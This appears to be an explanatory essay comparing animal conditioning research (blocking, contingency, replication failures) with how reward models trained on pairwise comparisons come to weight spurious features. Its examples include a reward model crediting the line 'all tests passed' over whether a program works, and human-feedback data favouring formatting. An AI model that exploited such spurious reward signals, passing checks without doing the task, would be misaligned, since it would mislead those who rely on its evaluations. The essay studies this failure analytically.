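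Later recordings suggest how the circuit might represent errors of different sizes. In *The Effect of Nucleo-Olivary Stimulation on Climbing Fiber EPSPs in Purkinje Cells* (2024), researchers stimulated the inhibitory pathway in ferrets and recorded from individual cells in the cerebellum. The cells became less likely to receive a signal from the olive, but the signals that did arrive contained as many pulses as before. A smaller error might therefore make the signals less frequent rather than weaker.

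### Looking back from the reward

Since 2022, some neuroscientists have argued that dopamine does not signal a prediction error at all. They propose that when a reward arrives, an animal looks back for its likely cause. Their theory is called ANCCR, short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) gives its basic equation:

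retrospective contingency = memory of the cue when rewards occur − memory of the cue in general

Each memory is a running average. If a cue is fresher in memory when rewards arrive than at other times, the animal treats it as a possible cause of reward.

We can approximate this with the earlier example of 100 intervals, in which a tone was on in 20 and 10 of those contained a shock. ΔP is how much more likely a shock is when the tone is on than when it is off. The retrospective measure is the share of shocks that occurred with the tone on, minus the share of all intervals with the tone on. If no shocks occur in silence, the tone was on for every shock but in only 20% of intervals, so the difference is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If 40 shocks also occur in silence, the tone was on for 10 of 50 shocks, so the difference is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Both measures therefore explain why random shocks prevent conditioning.

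This equation is applied to one cue at a time, so it does not produce blocking by itself. In Kamin's compound trials, the light was on before every shock and off for most of the session. A retrospective theory needs another step to reduce the light's credit because the noise already accounts for the shock.

The two approaches also make different predictions about rewards that arrive without the cue. Qian and colleagues found that such rewards weakened learning about the cue more when they came without warning than when another cue signalled them. This resembles Durlach's result with pigeons, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule explains by competition from the context. The simple retrospective measure predicts no difference, because the extra rewards come without the first cue in both cases.

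*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the retrospective theory by arguing that animals may generalise between two cues that precede the same reward, treating them partly as one. When a second cue signals the extra rewards, every reward still follows some cue, and this shared association protects the first cue. The explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption to explain a result that the error theory already predicts. It would be better supported if the protection weakened as the two cues became easier to tell apart.

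The speed of learning provides better evidence for the retrospective theory. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. When rewards came ten times less often, each had about ten times the effect, so the mice learned as much in an hour from a few rewards as from many. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives every trial the same learning rate, so it wrongly predicts that more trials in an hour will produce more learning. The retrospective theory explains the proportionality. An error-correction rule could also reproduce it if its learning rate increased with the time between rewards, but the original rule doesn't require this.

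## How reliable is the protection in animals and people?

Blocking protects an animal from redundant cues only if it happens reliably, whatever its mechanism. The effect is real, but it can shrink or disappear when the cues, the animals or the task change. People can also come to believe that two events are linked when their contingency is zero.

### Fifteen attempts in mice and rats

In about 2004, the psychologist Tom Beckers and his colleagues set out to establish a blocking procedure for rodents that would work every time. Some of them had obtained blocking before and expected little trouble. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports that the group ran 15 experiments on 299 animals and never found a statistically reliable blocking effect.

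All the experiments had the same basic plan. One group first learned that cue A signalled an outcome, while a control group learned the same about a different cue, B. Both groups then received the outcome with A and a third cue, X, presented together. Finally, both were tested with X alone. If blocking occurred, the group trained with A would respond less to X than the control group. The outcome was a shock in Experiments 1 to 10 and food in the others.

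| Experiments | Animals | Cues A and B | Cue X | Response to X at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 mice | Lights | Pulsing tone | Strong fear in both groups |
| 2 and 3 | 46 mice | Tones | Flashing light | Almost no fear in either group |
| 4 | 20 mice | Lights | Tone | Slightly less fear after training with A, but not reliably |
| 5 and 6 | 48 rats | Low tone and clicks | White noise | A hint of blocking in 5 (p = 0.08), none in 6 |
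| 7 to 10 | 32 rats | Two tones | Clicks | A hint in 7 and 8, none in 9 and 10 |
| 11 to 14 | 72 rats | Various sounds | Another sound | A hint in 11 to 13, none in 14 |
| 15 | 60 rats | Tone and white noise | Light | Almost none in either group |

The last experiment copied a successful one from Taylor, Joseph and colleagues (2008), *Target-absent controls in blocking experiments with rats*. The journal's editor approved the plan in advance, and the sample was large enough for a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The rats learned about A and B as intended, but neither group then responded to the light. When the researchers later paired the light alone with food, the rats began responding to the light within one session. They could therefore see the light and learn about it, but the accompanying sound had apparently overshadowed it in both groups.

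Across all 15 experiments, Maes and colleagues calculated that the results were about eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. When they added 11 blocking effects from two earlier reports by members of the team, the odds became more than 100 to 1 in favour of blocking. The combined set included nearly every rodent blocking experiment that any of them had worked on, so selective publication can't explain the positive result. Blocking exists, but the same researchers found it repeatedly in some experiments and not at all in others.

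Only some of the failures to find blocking involved a spurious association. In Experiments 2, 3 and 15, the animals gave the redundant light almost no credit whether or not they had already learned about A, so they did not acquire a spurious association. In Experiment 1 and most of the experiments with rats and shocks, the animals strongly feared the redundant cue, which blocking should have prevented. Some blocking could still have gone undetected in these experiments, because animals that have stopped working for food cannot show any more fear.

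### Were the cues too similar?

In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto replied that most of these results were unsurprising because A and X were both sounds in Experiments 5 to 14. The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a pair of cues as the sum of its parts, so everything an animal has learned about A carries over to A and X together. In several later theories, the animal can perceive the pair partly as a new pattern, especially when the two cues are alike. Only some of the learning about A then carries over, so the outcome is surprising again. If A has a strength of 0.94 and only half of it carries over, the first prediction error is 0.53 instead of 0.06, and the animal can still learn a lot about X.

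Soto's evidence for this came partly from rabbits. After being trained on two cues separately, the rabbits responded more to the pair than to either cue alone if one was a sound and the other a light, but not if both belonged to the same sense. Soto said he knew of no study that had directly tested whether similar cues weaken blocking.

He explained the other five failures differently. In three of them, the control group barely responded to X, so there was little responding for blocking to reduce. The remaining two tested whether a light would block a tone in mice, and the tone may have been much more salient than the light. Another laboratory had found that a light could block a sound in mice only if training with the light continued well after the response to it had levelled off.

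In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* (2018), Maes, Krypotos and colleagues objected that Soto's models generally predict weaker blocking when cues are similar, not its absence. The models predict no blocking only in an extreme case, and they give no way to tell in advance when that case applies. Many published experiments, including the team's own earlier ones, had found blocking with two sounds. Two of Soto's three models also predict a weak response to X in both groups, but most of the team's animals responded strongly. The team accepted that differences in salience might explain some of the failures.

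They also argued that ten failures in a row were too unlikely to be due to chance. They estimated from the size of published effects that each of the ten experiments with similar cues had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, which would put the chance of missing it every time below 0.01%. But their first paper suggests that selective publication makes blocking look more robust than it is, so the 70% may be too high. If each experiment had a 30% chance of detecting blocking, all ten would miss it about 3% of the time. Experiments 7 to 10 had only four rats in each group, so they could reliably detect only a very large effect.

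Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, made three further criticisms, the first being that Maes and colleagues had chosen cues that were unequal in salience or not independent. Even a light and a tone can resemble each other if both pulse. He had once trained dogs to lift a paw for a pulsing tone but not a steady one, and they immediately did the same with pulsing and steady lights. However, he found blocking in pigeons whether the two cues involved the same sense or different ones, which weakens Soto's explanation.

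Seraganian also objected to averaging the response to X over several presentations without the outcome, because extinction during the test could make the groups' responses more similar. Kamin had relied on a single presentation, but Azorlosa and Cicala found blocking with repeated presentations.

His third criticism was that Maes and colleagues used a single kind of control group, and he concluded that they had tested a distorted version of Kamin's effect. This seems unfair to their final experiment, which followed a published procedure closely, and they never denied that blocking exists. Soto and Seraganian offer plausible reasons for individual failures, but these are mostly explanations after the fact. Either way, blocking depends on details that the original Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't include, and researchers cannot yet say reliably which ones matter.

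Other kinds of cue competition depend on the procedure too. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite experiments in which overshadowing of fear in rats weakened with longer training, longer cues, shorter gaps between trials or a weaker contingency. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, by contrast, two cues trained together should share a fixed total of associative strength however long training lasts. Blocking in rats can also weaken when the new cue appears with two familiar cues rather than one, although the rule implies that the second familiar cue should not help the animal learn. And when the new cue is a lever that enters the chamber before food, rats may press it as if no blocking had occurred.

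### What has the control group experienced?

Some published blocking effects may not be blocking. To show blocking, an experimenter must compare animals that have learned about A with animals that have not. The second group must do something else during the first stage, and each common choice introduces another difference between the groups.

| First stage for the control group | Other possible reason for a stronger response to the new cue |
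|---|---|
| No training | The control animals are less used to the outcome |
| Outcomes without a signal | The surroundings become associated with the outcome |
| A cue without the outcome, which later accompanies the new cue | That cue competes less, so the animals learn more than usual about the new one |
| Another cue, B, with the outcome | Learning about B spreads to the new cue |

Kamin's compound-only rats belong in the first row, although he also ran a group that received as many shocks as the blocked rats. Waelti and colleagues' monkeys belong in the third row, because they had seen picture B without juice before it accompanied Y. As Maes and colleagues point out, a stronger response to Y than to X could reflect greater learning about Y as well as blocking of X. But the monkeys hardly licked for X, so they had learned little about it.

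Taylor and colleagues compared several of these controls in rats. Rats that had earlier received outcomes without a signal responded more to X than even rats that had received only the trials with A and X. A researcher who used the first group as a control could therefore mistake its increased response for blocking in the other group.

Using B avoids that problem, but rats might respond more to any new cue if two different cues have signalled food instead of one. Taylor and colleagues tested this by leaving X out of training. One group received food after A throughout, and the other received food first after B and later after A. When X appeared in the test, both groups responded to it equally. Learning about B therefore did not spread to X in a way that could imitate blocking, which is why Maes and colleagues preferred the control that uses B.

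Work on honeybees had raised a similar concern. In a procedure that should not have produced ordinary blocking, bees responded less to X if earlier outcomes had followed A than if those outcomes had come without a signal. Guez and Miller, in *Blocking and pseudoblocking*, looked for this effect in rats that learned to fear a cue. Simple overshadowing could explain the rats' behaviour, but not the results of the usual blocking design. The control experiments therefore support the view that blocking exists, but suggest that the published record exaggerates its size and reliability.

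### Redundant cues and uninformative cues

Even when blocking occurs, it may leave a stronger association than the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts. John Pearce, Metin Uengoer and their colleagues compared two cues, X and Y, that a learner didn't need to predict an outcome. In intermixed trials, the outcome followed A alone, A with X, and B with Y, but not C with Y. X was redundant because A already predicted the outcome. Y was uninformative because it appeared equally often with and without the outcome, while B and C signaled whether the outcome would occur.

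The rule predicts a stronger response to Y. The strength of A must approach 1, because the outcome follows A alone. The strengths of A and X must also total 1, which leaves 0 for X. For the other cues, suppose all strengths start at 0 and all cues are equally salient. Every change in B or C is matched by an equal change in Y, so

V_Y = V_B + V_C

When learning is complete, V_B + V_Y = 1 and V_C + V_Y = 0. Substituting these into the first equation gives V_Y = 1 − 2V_Y, so Y has a strength of 1/3, B has 2/3 and C has −1/3.

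Animals and people instead respond more to X than to Y, which is called the redundancy effect. The prediction is still wrong if training stops before learning is complete. With a learning rate of 0.3 and the trials in the order given, X and Y both have a strength of 0.21 after one round of the four trials. After two rounds, Y has a strength of 0.28 and X has 0.25. The prediction is also wrong if outcomes and their absence have different learning rates, because the equation for V_Y still holds.

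The rule can still predict the right order, with a stronger response to X than to Y, if the cues have something in common. They may all be sounds, or all foods in a list. We can treat this common element as a further cue that is present on every trial, including the tests. If it is three times as salient as the other cues, its strength settles at 0.67, with X at 0 and Y at −0.11. The predicted response is then 0.67 to X and 0.56 to Y. But if the common element is only as salient as the other cues, the rule predicts a tie, so this explanation needs evidence about what the cues share.

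People may also be reasoning correctly, as in the earlier example of shrimp and peanuts. If each letter is a food, reactions to A alone and to A with X leave the probability that X is harmful at 1/2. Y must be harmless, because eating it with C causes no reaction. Someone who reasons this way should be more suspicious of X than of Y. If the effect depends on uncertainty about X, it should disappear when people know that reactions add up, so that two harmful foods cause a stronger reaction than one.

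A simpler possibility is that learners give some weight to how often the outcome followed each cue, which was every time for X but only half the time for Y. The old idea that pairings produce associations would then be partly right even when other cues compete.

Whichever explanation is correct, it is harder to dismiss a feature that has never accompanied failure, such as the line "all tests passed" in the earlier example, than one that has, such as long comments.

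### How large is blocking in people?

In the three experiments in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett, 2023), each with 200 participants, people predicted whether foods would cause an allergic reaction. They first learned that food A caused a reaction and food C did not. They then saw a reaction to A and B together, and to C and D together. Blocking would make them less likely to expect a reaction to B than to D. The table gives this difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

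| Experiment | Average allergy estimate for B | Average allergy estimate for D | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The first experiment found very little blocking. Half the participants had first learned that the effects of two harmful foods add up, and blocking was reliable only in that half (d = 0.22, compared with 0.08 for the others). For the later experiments, the researchers added pairs of harmless foods to make the task harder and had everyone complete both versions.

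Most of the apparent increase in blocking between the first two experiments came from D, whose estimate rose by about 0.24, while the estimate for B fell by only 0.07. People had learned that C was safe, so they could work out that D caused the reaction to C and D together. The larger values of d may therefore partly measure how well people identified D as harmful. Their estimates for B remained near 0.5, which is about what someone should conclude if the effects of foods do not add up. But the estimates were almost the same when people had learned that effects do add up. They could then have concluded that B was harmless, but most apparently did not.

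Blocking also varies from person to person, though it is not clear why. Ongchoco and colleagues asked people whether one event might have served a purpose for another, unrelated event, such as a power cut for a later pay rise. Those who saw more purpose in such events showed weaker blocking in the version without added effects. Humpston, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of absence*, used a food-poisoning task with 102 people and found no relation between blocking and unusual experiences or delusion-like beliefs. They compared the blocked food with a food from a pair in which neither was familiar, which avoids the problem with D in the allergy study. The two studies used different questionnaires and tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

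Blocking may not occur at all in tasks that involve finding a place. Deery and Commins (2025), in *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, asked 60 people to find a hidden target in a circular virtual pool. One group had eight trials with a bright light on the north wall, then eight more with a green square added on the east wall. A second group had only the trials with both landmarks. A third began with a green triangle, then had the same trials with the light and the square.

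All three groups then searched with only the green square visible. The first group spent 54% of the time in the correct quarter of the pool, compared with 59% and 46% for the other two. These differences were not reliable, and all three groups spent well over the 25% expected by chance there. Knowing how to find the target from the light had not stopped people from learning to find it from the square.

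Deery and Commins suggest that people added the square to a mental map of the pool. On this view, a new landmark is worth learning because it shows how places relate to each other, even if the person can already find the target. But an earlier study that did find blocking used 20 trials before adding new landmarks, and four landmarks at each stage instead of one. With twenty people per group, the study by Deery and Commins could also have missed a small effect. The result is good evidence against strong blocking in this task.

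### Seeing a link where there is none

Blocking concerns cues that do accompany the outcome, but people can also make mistakes in the simpler case where the outcome is equally likely with and without the cue. Suppose an illness clears up within a week in 80% of patients, whether or not they take a pill. Of 100 patients, 80 take the pill and 64 of them recover. Of the 20 who do not take it, 16 recover. The contingency is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, but 64 patients recovered after taking the pill.

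People tend to judge such a pill effective, which psychologists call an illusion of causality. The illusion is stronger when the outcome is frequent. In a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, students could press a button or leave it alone, but they had no control over a light. Those who were not depressed thought they had considerable control if the light came on often. Helena Matute and her colleagues have studied the illusion with imaginary medicines. People's belief in a useless medicine grows with the proportion of patients who recover and with the proportion who take it.

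The Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce this pattern early in learning. On the first trial, before the context has gained any strength, the average gain for the cue is

αβ × P(cue) × P(outcome)

This is 16 times as large when both probabilities are 0.8 as when both are 0.2, although the contingency is 0 in both cases. This strength should later fade, as with a tone under random shocks. An illusion that persisted through long training would need another explanation, perhaps that people give too much weight to cases where the cue and outcome occur together.

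In everyday life, people may not correct the mistake over time, because they often choose how much evidence they see. Someone who believes in the pill will take it whenever they fall ill, so they will have no untreated illnesses for comparison.

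## Does training on pairwise comparisons follow the same learning rule?

Someone who takes a pill for every illness never learns how quickly they would have recovered without it. Each comparison in a reward model's training data includes a rejected response as well as a chosen one, so the data do not have this gap. How well this protects the model from spurious features depends on how each comparison updates the model.

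### One error for all the features

Suppose a reward model scores a response by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. The features might be whether a program works and whether it has long comments. For each comparison, let Δφ be the features of the winning response minus those of the losing one. If w stands for the weights, the margin is w·Δφ, which means each difference times its weight, added together. Gradient descent on the loss −log σ(w·Δφ) changes the weights by

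Δw = η(1 − σ(w·Δφ))Δφ

where η is the learning rate. The part in brackets is the error, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. All the features share this error, and each weight changes by the error times that feature's own difference. A weight grows when the winner has more of the feature and shrinks when the loser does. It hardly changes when the features together already predict the choice.

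In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, all the cues present on a trial also share one error. Moya and colleagues derive the gradient above for direct preference optimization and show that training a linear reward model is a special case. They do not discuss conditioning. The comparison with animals is ours, and we make it because both rules fit a regression by gradient descent. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, like the delta rule, fits a least-squares regression, while reward-model training fits a logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out.

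The logistic function makes blocking less complete. Suppose η is 1. In eight comparisons, the winner has feature A and the loser does not. A's weight rises to 2.05, which gives the winner a probability of 0.89. In eight more comparisons, the winner has both A and a new feature X, and the loser has neither. A control model receives only the second set.

| Comparison with A and X | Error before, A already trained | Weight of X after, A already trained | Error before, control | Weight of X after, control |
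|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.769 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.560 | 0.064 | 1.405 |

X ends with 40% of the weight it has in the control, compared with about 6% in the earlier Rescorla-Wagner example. Part of this gap depends on the learning rates, but the errors also differ. The Rescorla-Wagner error reaches 0 when the strengths add up to λ, whereas a predicted probability never quite reaches 1, so some error remains and the weight of X keeps growing if people always choose the response with A and X. Kamin's rats, by contrast, learned no more about the light when he tripled the number of compound trials.

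Blocking works better when people are less consistent. If they chose the response with A 90% of the time, A's weight would stop growing, on average, at ln 9, or about 2.2. If they kept choosing it at that rate after X was added, the average error would be 0 and X would gain no weight.

### Every comparison contains a baseline

If both responses have a feature to the same degree, its difference is 0, so its weight does not change. Anything shared by all the responses to a prompt cancels in the same way.

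An animal must learn about the context before it can discount the context. Until then, a cue can gain strength merely because the cue and the outcome are both common. When a reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons, the first update to a feature's weight averages zero if responses with more of the feature win half the time, however common the feature is.

Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the comparisons in which length differs. We can treat each response as a trial and winning as the outcome. The probability of winning is 0.6 for the longer response and 0.4 for the shorter one, so ΔP is 0.2. In general, if the response with more of a feature wins with probability p, the feature's contingency is

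p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Nobody has to collect the second probability separately, since every win for a longer response is also a loss for a shorter one.

Cancellation also produces a stronger form of the relative validity effect. In that experiment, the light accompanied both the tone that predicted shock and the tone that predicted no shock, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule with equal learning rates still gives the light a strength of 1/3. In pairwise training, a feature that accompanies both the better and the worse response in every comparison gains no weight.

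But 2p − 1 is a plain contingency, not a conditional one. In the earlier example, 40 of 50 working programs and 15 of 50 broken ones had long comments. Suppose we pair every working program with every broken one, and people always choose the working program. Only the winner has long comments in 56% of the pairs, and only the loser has them in 6%. Programs with long comments therefore win 90% of the comparisons in which the comments differ, which gives a contingency of 0.81. Yet the working program wins every time, with or without long comments, so the conditional contingency of long comments is 0. Pairing the responses does not correct for this difference, so any correction has to come from the shared error.

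The table sets out how the parts of the two rules correspond.

| Conditioning | Comparison training | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A cue is present | A feature differs between the responses | The loser may have more of it |
| Outcome, λ | People's choice, coded as 1 | Every comparison has an outcome |
| Predicted outcome, ΣV | Predicted probability, σ(w·Δφ) | It approaches 1 but never reaches it |
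| Context | The prompt and any shared features | They cancel immediately |
| Contingency, ΔP | 2p − 1 | The baseline is built in |
| Salience, α | The squared size of the feature's difference | A larger difference counts twice over |
| Conditioned inhibitor | A feature with a negative weight | Losing responses can produce it directly |
| A cue trained first | No equivalent if developers shuffle the data | The fastest-learned feature takes its place |

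### Which feature gains weight fastest?

The size of a feature's difference affects both how fast the feature's weight grows and how much each unit of that weight adds to the margin. Suppose every winning program works and ends with the line "all tests passed", every losing program is broken and lacks the line, and both weights start at 0. If the difference in the model's representation is 1 for whether the program works and 3 for the line, the line's weight grows three times as fast and each unit of it adds three times as much to the margin. The line therefore contributes nine times as much as whether the program works, or 90% of the total margin.

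In their test of reward-model training, Moya and colleagues describe five items by three quality features and one spurious feature, which is present exactly when the second quality feature is. The true weights of the second quality feature and the spurious feature are 0.1 and 0, but only the sum of the two weights affects any comparison. If we leave aside the quarter of the data labelled as ties, and both weights start at 0, gradient descent gives each feature a weight of 0.05, which is overshadowing between two equally salient cues.

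Blocking could protect a reward model if the model learned about quality first, as Kamin's rats learned about the noise before the light. But developers usually shuffle their comparisons, so there is no earlier phase in which quality appears without the spurious cues. Whichever feature gains weight fastest reduces the shared error and leaves less error to drive learning about the others, as Kamin suggested might happen in overshadowing.

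The feature a reward model learns fastest may not be the one that makes a response good. A model may have to follow a program's whole logic to tell whether it works, but it can recognise "all tests passed" from the last line. Earlier training as a language model affects which features the reward model can represent easily, so it may act more like a difference in salience than like Kamin's noise trials. Salience can also weaken blocking that has already begun. When Fixman and colleagues made the added cues more salient in a simulation, the blocking effect appeared smaller.

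Neural networks show a similar effect, called gradient starvation, in which gradient descent fits the easier features early and leaves little error to drive learning of the harder ones. Moya and colleagues say that this theory concerns losses on single examples and does not extend to comparisons. For a linear reward, however, a comparison is a single example whose input is Δφ, so the same competition should occur.

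Shuffling helps when two features are not perfectly redundant, because comparisons that separate them keep appearing throughout training and can correct an early mistake.

### Two sources of spurious weight

Moya and colleagues nevertheless argue that spurious features usually keep some weight, even with unlimited data. In a summary for general readers, they conclude that more training data will not solve the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes.

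Their argument starts from the point at which the average update is 0. When the margin m is small, the error 1 − σ(m) is close to 1/2 − m/4. This approximation is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. Substituting it into the average update gives

Σθ = (2/β)μ

θ stands for the learned weights, measured as changes from the reference model in direct preference optimization. For a reward model, β is 1 and the reference weights are 0. The vector μ is the average of Δφ, or how much more of each feature the winners have on average. The matrix Σ contains the average product of each pair of feature differences. Its entries show how much each feature varies within comparisons and which features vary together.

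With one quality feature c and one spurious feature s, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β)(Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_sc μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_sc²)

Moya and colleagues call the term with μ_s "mean spurious bias". It is positive when winners have more of the spurious feature than losers. If the feature differs by exactly 1 in every comparison, μ_s equals 2p − 1, so this term reflects plain contingency. They call the term with Σ_sc "correlation leakage", and it appears when the spurious feature varies with quality.

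Theorem 4.1 of their paper covers data in which no feature is perfectly redundant. They conclude that the spurious weight is "generically" not zero if there is mean bias or correlation with quality. They describe leakage as weight meant for quality passing to the spurious feature. But the leakage term has a minus sign, so it lowers the spurious weight when quality helps a response win and the two features are positively correlated.

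To see how the terms combine, suppose β is 1, μ_c is 0.2, each feature's average squared difference is 1, and the average product of the two differences is 0.5. The table shows the weights for three values of μ_s.

| μ_s | Mean-bias term | Leakage term | Spurious weight | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

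In the first row, the spurious feature accompanies quality, but winners have no more of it than losers. The feature must therefore have counted against the responses that had it, so it receives a negative weight. Similarly, a cue becomes a conditioned inhibitor when it appears with a good predictor of food but no food follows. In the last row, winners have more of the feature than we would expect from its link with quality, so it receives a positive weight.

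In the middle row, there is both mean bias and correlation with quality, yet the spurious weight is 0. The formula shows when this happens. The two terms cancel if

μ_s = (Σ_sc / Σ_cc) μ_c

The right-hand side is the average spurious difference we would expect from the quality difference alone. The learned weight is therefore 0 when adding the feature to a linear regression on quality does not improve the prediction of the winner. The Rescorla-Wagner rule provides the same protection after long, mixed training.

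### Does the exception matter?

The middle row describes an important case. Suppose people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model that depends only on quality. List the two responses in random order, and let δ be the first response's features minus the second's. The first response wins with probability σ(θ†·δ), where θ† contains the true weights and its spurious entries are 0. The average difference between winners and losers is then

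μ = average of (2σ(θ†·δ) − 1)δ

For small margins, 2σ(z) − 1 is close to z/2, so μ = Σθ†/2. Substituting this into the equilibrium for a reward model gives Σθ = Σθ†, so the learned weights equal the true weights and the spurious weight is 0. In this case, the mean bias exists only because the spurious feature is correlated with quality, and the leakage term cancels it exactly.

The margins do not have to be small. Average logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and the true weights achieve this. If no feature is redundant, they are the only weights that do, so the estimate of the spurious weight approaches 0 as the number of comparisons grows.

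In their appendix, Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms might cancel exactly. They set this possibility aside because "generically" means outside a set of measure zero. A line on a sheet of paper is such a set, since a point chosen at random from the sheet has zero probability of landing on it. Similarly, if we chose μ and Σ independently and at random, they would almost never satisfy the equation for cancellation.

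But people's choices connect μ to Σ. Moya and colleagues set the true spurious weights to 0 because they assume that spurious features do not affect preferences. If choices also follow a Bradley-Terry model in the quality features, every dataset falls on the line, apart from sampling error. The "generically" claim therefore holds only if something moves the data off the line, so that winners have more or less of the spurious feature than quality explains.

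Moya and colleagues say that their theory does not require people to follow a Bradley-Terry model and depends only on the statistics of the feature differences. The theory therefore allows other choice rules, but many of those also produce no spurious weight. If the average spurious difference is proportional to the quality difference, as it is when the differences follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, then a model with the best quality weight and no spurious weight makes errors that are uncorrelated with the spurious feature. This holds for any rule that connects quality to choice, and adding spurious weight would not reduce the loss as long as the best quality weight is finite.

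The same exception applies to *Selective Tie Learning*, a later paper by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026). They assume that preferences depend only on quality features and again give mean bias and leakage as the two sources of spurious weight. They add that using spurious correlations that predict the winner can lower the training loss. This is true early in training, but not at the optimum if the quality features already give the correct probabilities.

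### What the simulations tested

In their appendix, Moya and colleagues used three simulations to show what is needed to produce a lasting spurious weight. They repeated each simulation 30 times, using five quality features, five spurious features and 10,000 comparisons.

In the first, they drew Δφ from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean, without simulating any choices. The learned spurious weights rose towards the predicted level. However, this way of generating data implies a choice rule. Suppose the distribution has mean μ and covariance matrix C, and we list each pair in random order. If δ is the first response's features minus the second's, the first response wins with probability σ(2μ·C⁻¹δ). This is a Bradley-Terry model with weights 2C⁻¹μ. If μ and C are arbitrary, those weights will usually include spurious features, so the data behave as if people preferred them.

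In another simulation, people's choices explicitly depended on both kinds of feature, which departs from the assumption that spurious features do not affect preferences. A reward model whose task is to predict these choices should learn weights on the spurious features, so the simulation demonstrates the problem of people liking the wrong things.

The remaining simulation tests the disputed case. The quality and spurious features were correlated and normally distributed, and choices followed a Bradley-Terry model based on quality alone, so the best spurious weights for unlimited data are 0. The size of the learned spurious weights rose above the predicted level and then drifted downwards, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation.

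Unfinished training could also explain it. Under the linear approximation, with their learning rate of 0.005 and β of 0.5, an error shrinks slowly along any combination of features that varies little. If the average squared difference along that combination is 0.25, 31% of the initial error remains after 15,000 steps. Large margins would slow the correction further. We should expect the downward drift if the model first gives credit for plain contingency and later corrects it.

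They also trained models on up to 50,000 comparisons and then reversed the spurious correlation. Accuracy stayed just below chance however many comparisons they used. Their stated rule makes choices depend only on quality, and with normally distributed features that rule alone should not produce such a failure. So the spurious features probably carried information about the choice that the quality features did not. Their limit on the overall size of the weights might have left some weight on the spurious features, but it seems unlikely to explain below-chance accuracy.

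### How a coincidence can keep its weight

Even when the spurious weight would eventually fall to 0, training may stop too soon, because developers often train a reward model for only one pass through the data. The first update is proportional to μ, so the spurious feature initially gains weight from contingency alone. In the example in the table's middle row, with a learning rate of 0.01, the spurious weight reaches about 0.08 after some 440 comparisons, when the quality weight is 0.25. After 2,000 comparisons, the spurious weight has fallen to 0.02. If the average product of the two differences is 0.95 instead of 0.5, the spurious weight is still 0.16 after 2,000 comparisons and the quality weight is only 0.24. Two features that almost always occur together are nearly as hard to separate as perfectly redundant ones.

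Perfectly consistent choices cause a different problem. In the comparisons between working and broken programs, people always chose the working one. The weight for working therefore grows without limit, and no finite set of weights is best. Along the way, the weight for long comments does not return to 0. It approaches the value at which the pull from the 56% of pairs in which only the winner has long comments balances the pull from the 6% in which only the loser does:

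w = ½ ln(0.56 / 0.06) ≈ 1.12

The model then predicts the choice between a working and a broken program almost perfectly. But if it compares two working programs, it gives the one with long comments a 75% chance of winning, although people have no such preference. Occasional human mistakes would prevent this. If people chose the broken program 5% of the time, regardless of its comments, the best weight for working would be ln 19, or about 2.9, and the best weight for long comments would be 0. Comparisons between equally good programs would show more directly that comment length doesn't affect people's choices.

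Cancellation can also fail if developers select comparisons after people have made their choices. Suppose they discard some of the comparisons in which the shorter response won, perhaps because the labelers disagreed about them. Length then predicts the winner in the remaining data, even between responses of equal quality, although length never influenced anyone's choice.

The cancellation depends on the model having features that capture what people were judging. Without a quality feature in the middle-row example, the leakage term would disappear. The spurious feature would then receive a weight of 0.2, half the true weight of quality, because it would be the model's only information about which response was better.

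## Why do reward models still give weight to coincidental features?

Error correction removes a spurious feature's weight only if people choose on quality alone, the model can measure quality, and training continues long enough on comparisons that separate the feature from quality. Each of these conditions can fail in practice, and several can fail at once.

### People may favour the feature itself

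Suppose people shown two equally good responses choose the one with headings and lists 62% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model gives this formatting a weight of 0.5, because σ(0.5) is about 0.62. A reward model with that weight predicts these choices as well as possible, so its errors average to zero and further training would not reduce the weight. More comparisons would only make the estimate of the weight more precise.

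Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched for such preferences in seven widely used datasets. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and took the difference between the two responses in each comparison. They then trained a small network to describe each difference with a few features, and used a language model to put the features into words. In data from LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' responses, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher at equal length. Refusing the user's request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while the people who labelled two other datasets disliked them.

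These figures do not show that formatting caused anyone's choice. Movva and colleagues controlled only for length when they estimated a feature's effect, so formatted responses may have won partly because they were clearer or better informed. They acknowledge that they can't establish causes, but point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it influenced people's choices.

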